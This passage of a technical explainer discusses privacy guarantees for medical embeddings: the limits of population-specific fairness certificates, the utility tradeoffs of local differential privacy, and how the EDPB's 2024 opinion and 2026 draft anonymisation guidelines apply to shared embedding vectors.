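These certificates apply only to the population that supplied the data. Suppose another hospital uses the three-cell embeddings. Its smokers fall into the cells in the same proportions as before, but its non-smokers fall into them in proportions of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The largest possible gap at this hospital is 0.30, which exceeds the limit of 0.26 correctly certified for the original population.

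B gives both groups equal weight, so a hospital with twice as many smokers can use the same certificate, as long as smokers and non-smokers each fall into the cells in the same proportions as before. A new task or a new definition of a diagnosis doesn't affect the limit, because the calculation uses no task labels. A new scanner or a different age range among smokers can invalidate the certificate.

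Jovanović and colleagues trained FARE on California census records from 2015 and evaluated it on records from 2016. The results were somewhat worse, even though the records were only a year apart and came from the same state. Luo and colleagues leave changes in the inputs and sensitive attributes to future work. A custodian who expects other hospitals to use the embeddings would need a labelled sample from each hospital, or a guarantee that doesn't depend on the population.

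### What differential privacy promises

Local differential privacy provides such a guarantee by adding randomness to each embedding. It requires that for any two inputs x and x′, and any possible embedding e,

P(e | x) ≤ 2^ε × P(e | x′)

Here ε is a privacy parameter, unrelated to FRG's limit on the gap. Researchers usually write e^ε instead of 2^ε, but Stadler and colleagues use powers of 2 to match their other definitions. Since every embedding could have come from every input, seeing one can multiply the odds that a person has an attribute by at most 2^ε. This bound holds for every attribute, attacker and population, and the custodian needs no labels for Z.

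The guarantee also limits how well recipients can predict the permitted label, because that label is an attribute too. If half the patients have a disease, the odds before seeing an embedding are 1 to 1. To let recipients diagnose it with 90% accuracy, the custodian must allow odds of 9 to 1, so 2^ε must be at least 9. The guarantee then allows an attacker to predict any other evenly split attribute with up to 90% accuracy. Limiting attackers to 55% accuracy would limit diagnosis to 55% as well.

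A particular attribute may leak much less than the limit allows. But the guarantee doesn't distinguish between information that recipients need and information that the custodian wants to hide. This helps explain why sentiment classifiers in the Eguard paper did little better than guessing on text embeddings protected by differential privacy.

Stadler and colleagues prove that local differential privacy with parameter ε implies least privilege with γ = ε. They conclude that least privilege can't be an alternative that sacrifices less usefulness, but their proofs show only that the two share an upper limit on usefulness, not that they sacrifice the same amount. The one-bit embedding in the earlier example satisfies least privilege with γ = 1 and allows 90% accuracy, while local differential privacy with ε = 1 would limit any encoder to 67% on the same task. Least privilege allows higher accuracy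 there because it averages over the population, whereas local differential privacy protects every individual, however unusual.

The guarantee also weakens with repeated releases. If the custodian releases two separately randomised embeddings of the same scan, each with a factor of 9, together they can multiply the odds by 81.

Developers can also use differential privacy during training, but this protects only the training records. It limits how much any one record can change the finished encoder, and so limits membership inference. It doesn't hide anything in the embedding that the encoder later produces for a new patient.

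### What European regulators ask for

European privacy law, the GDPR, doesn't apply to anonymous data, so a custodian may want to prove that a model or a set of embeddings is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on the GDPR, set out a standard for models in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). For a model trained on personal data to count as anonymous, two things must be very unlikely for every person in the training data:

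- someone extracts that person's data from the model;
- someone obtains that person's data by querying it, whether deliberately or by accident.

The opinion requires the likelihood to be "insignificant", not zero. National authorities must consider all the means that the model's owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including people who were not meant to have access. They should decide case by case from the owner's documentation, which can include evidence that the model resists state-of-the-art attacks.

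Unlike a mathematical certificate, this standard doesn't require protection against every conceivable attacker, so good attack tests can count in a custodian's favour even though they don't prove an upper limit on leakage. But the standard applies to each person, while FARE and FRG limit differences between groups. Embeddings could have a parity gap of zero and still allow an attacker to recognise one patient with an unusual skeleton. Local differential privacy is closer to the legal standard because it covers every individual.

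The opinion is about models and the people whose data trained them, so it applies more directly to an encoder than to embeddings of new patients. But one of its principles, that information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it, is relevant to both. A custodian therefore can't treat embeddings as anonymous merely because they are lists of numbers.

Newer draft guidance, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), appeared in July 2026 and covers datasets in general. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reports that the public could comment until October 30. Once final, the guidelines will replace a 2014 opinion, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

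The draft's three criteria are No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data that meet all three are anonymous, and data that fail one need further analysis. The EDPB warns that attackers are generally more likely to succeed against detailed data with one record per person and many dimensions. A file with 768 numbers for each patient fits that description. The earlier attacks on EEG embeddings linked recordings to known people and inferred features of the recordings.

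The same file can be anonymous for one party and personal data for another. In one of the draft's examples, a hospital sends an independent research institute extracts from patient records that don't identify anyone on their own. Whether the extracts are personal data for the institute depends on what it could do with them. In a shared embedding project, a participating hospital that can match vectors to its own patients would be in a very different position from an outside laboratory.

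If the laboratory is reasonably likely to be able to pass the embeddings to someone who may have the means to identify patients, the embeddings count as personal data for that transfer, both for the recipient and indirectly for the laboratory. A contract that forbids identification can support technical protection, but the EDPB doesn't treat it as equivalent to a legal ban.

The EDPB also expects the risk to grow as attacks improve and more outside information becomes available. Anonymous data become personal data again if the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, so the EDPB recommends periodic reassessment. For embeddings, this would mean repeating the attacks with newer methods while recipients still hold the old vectors.
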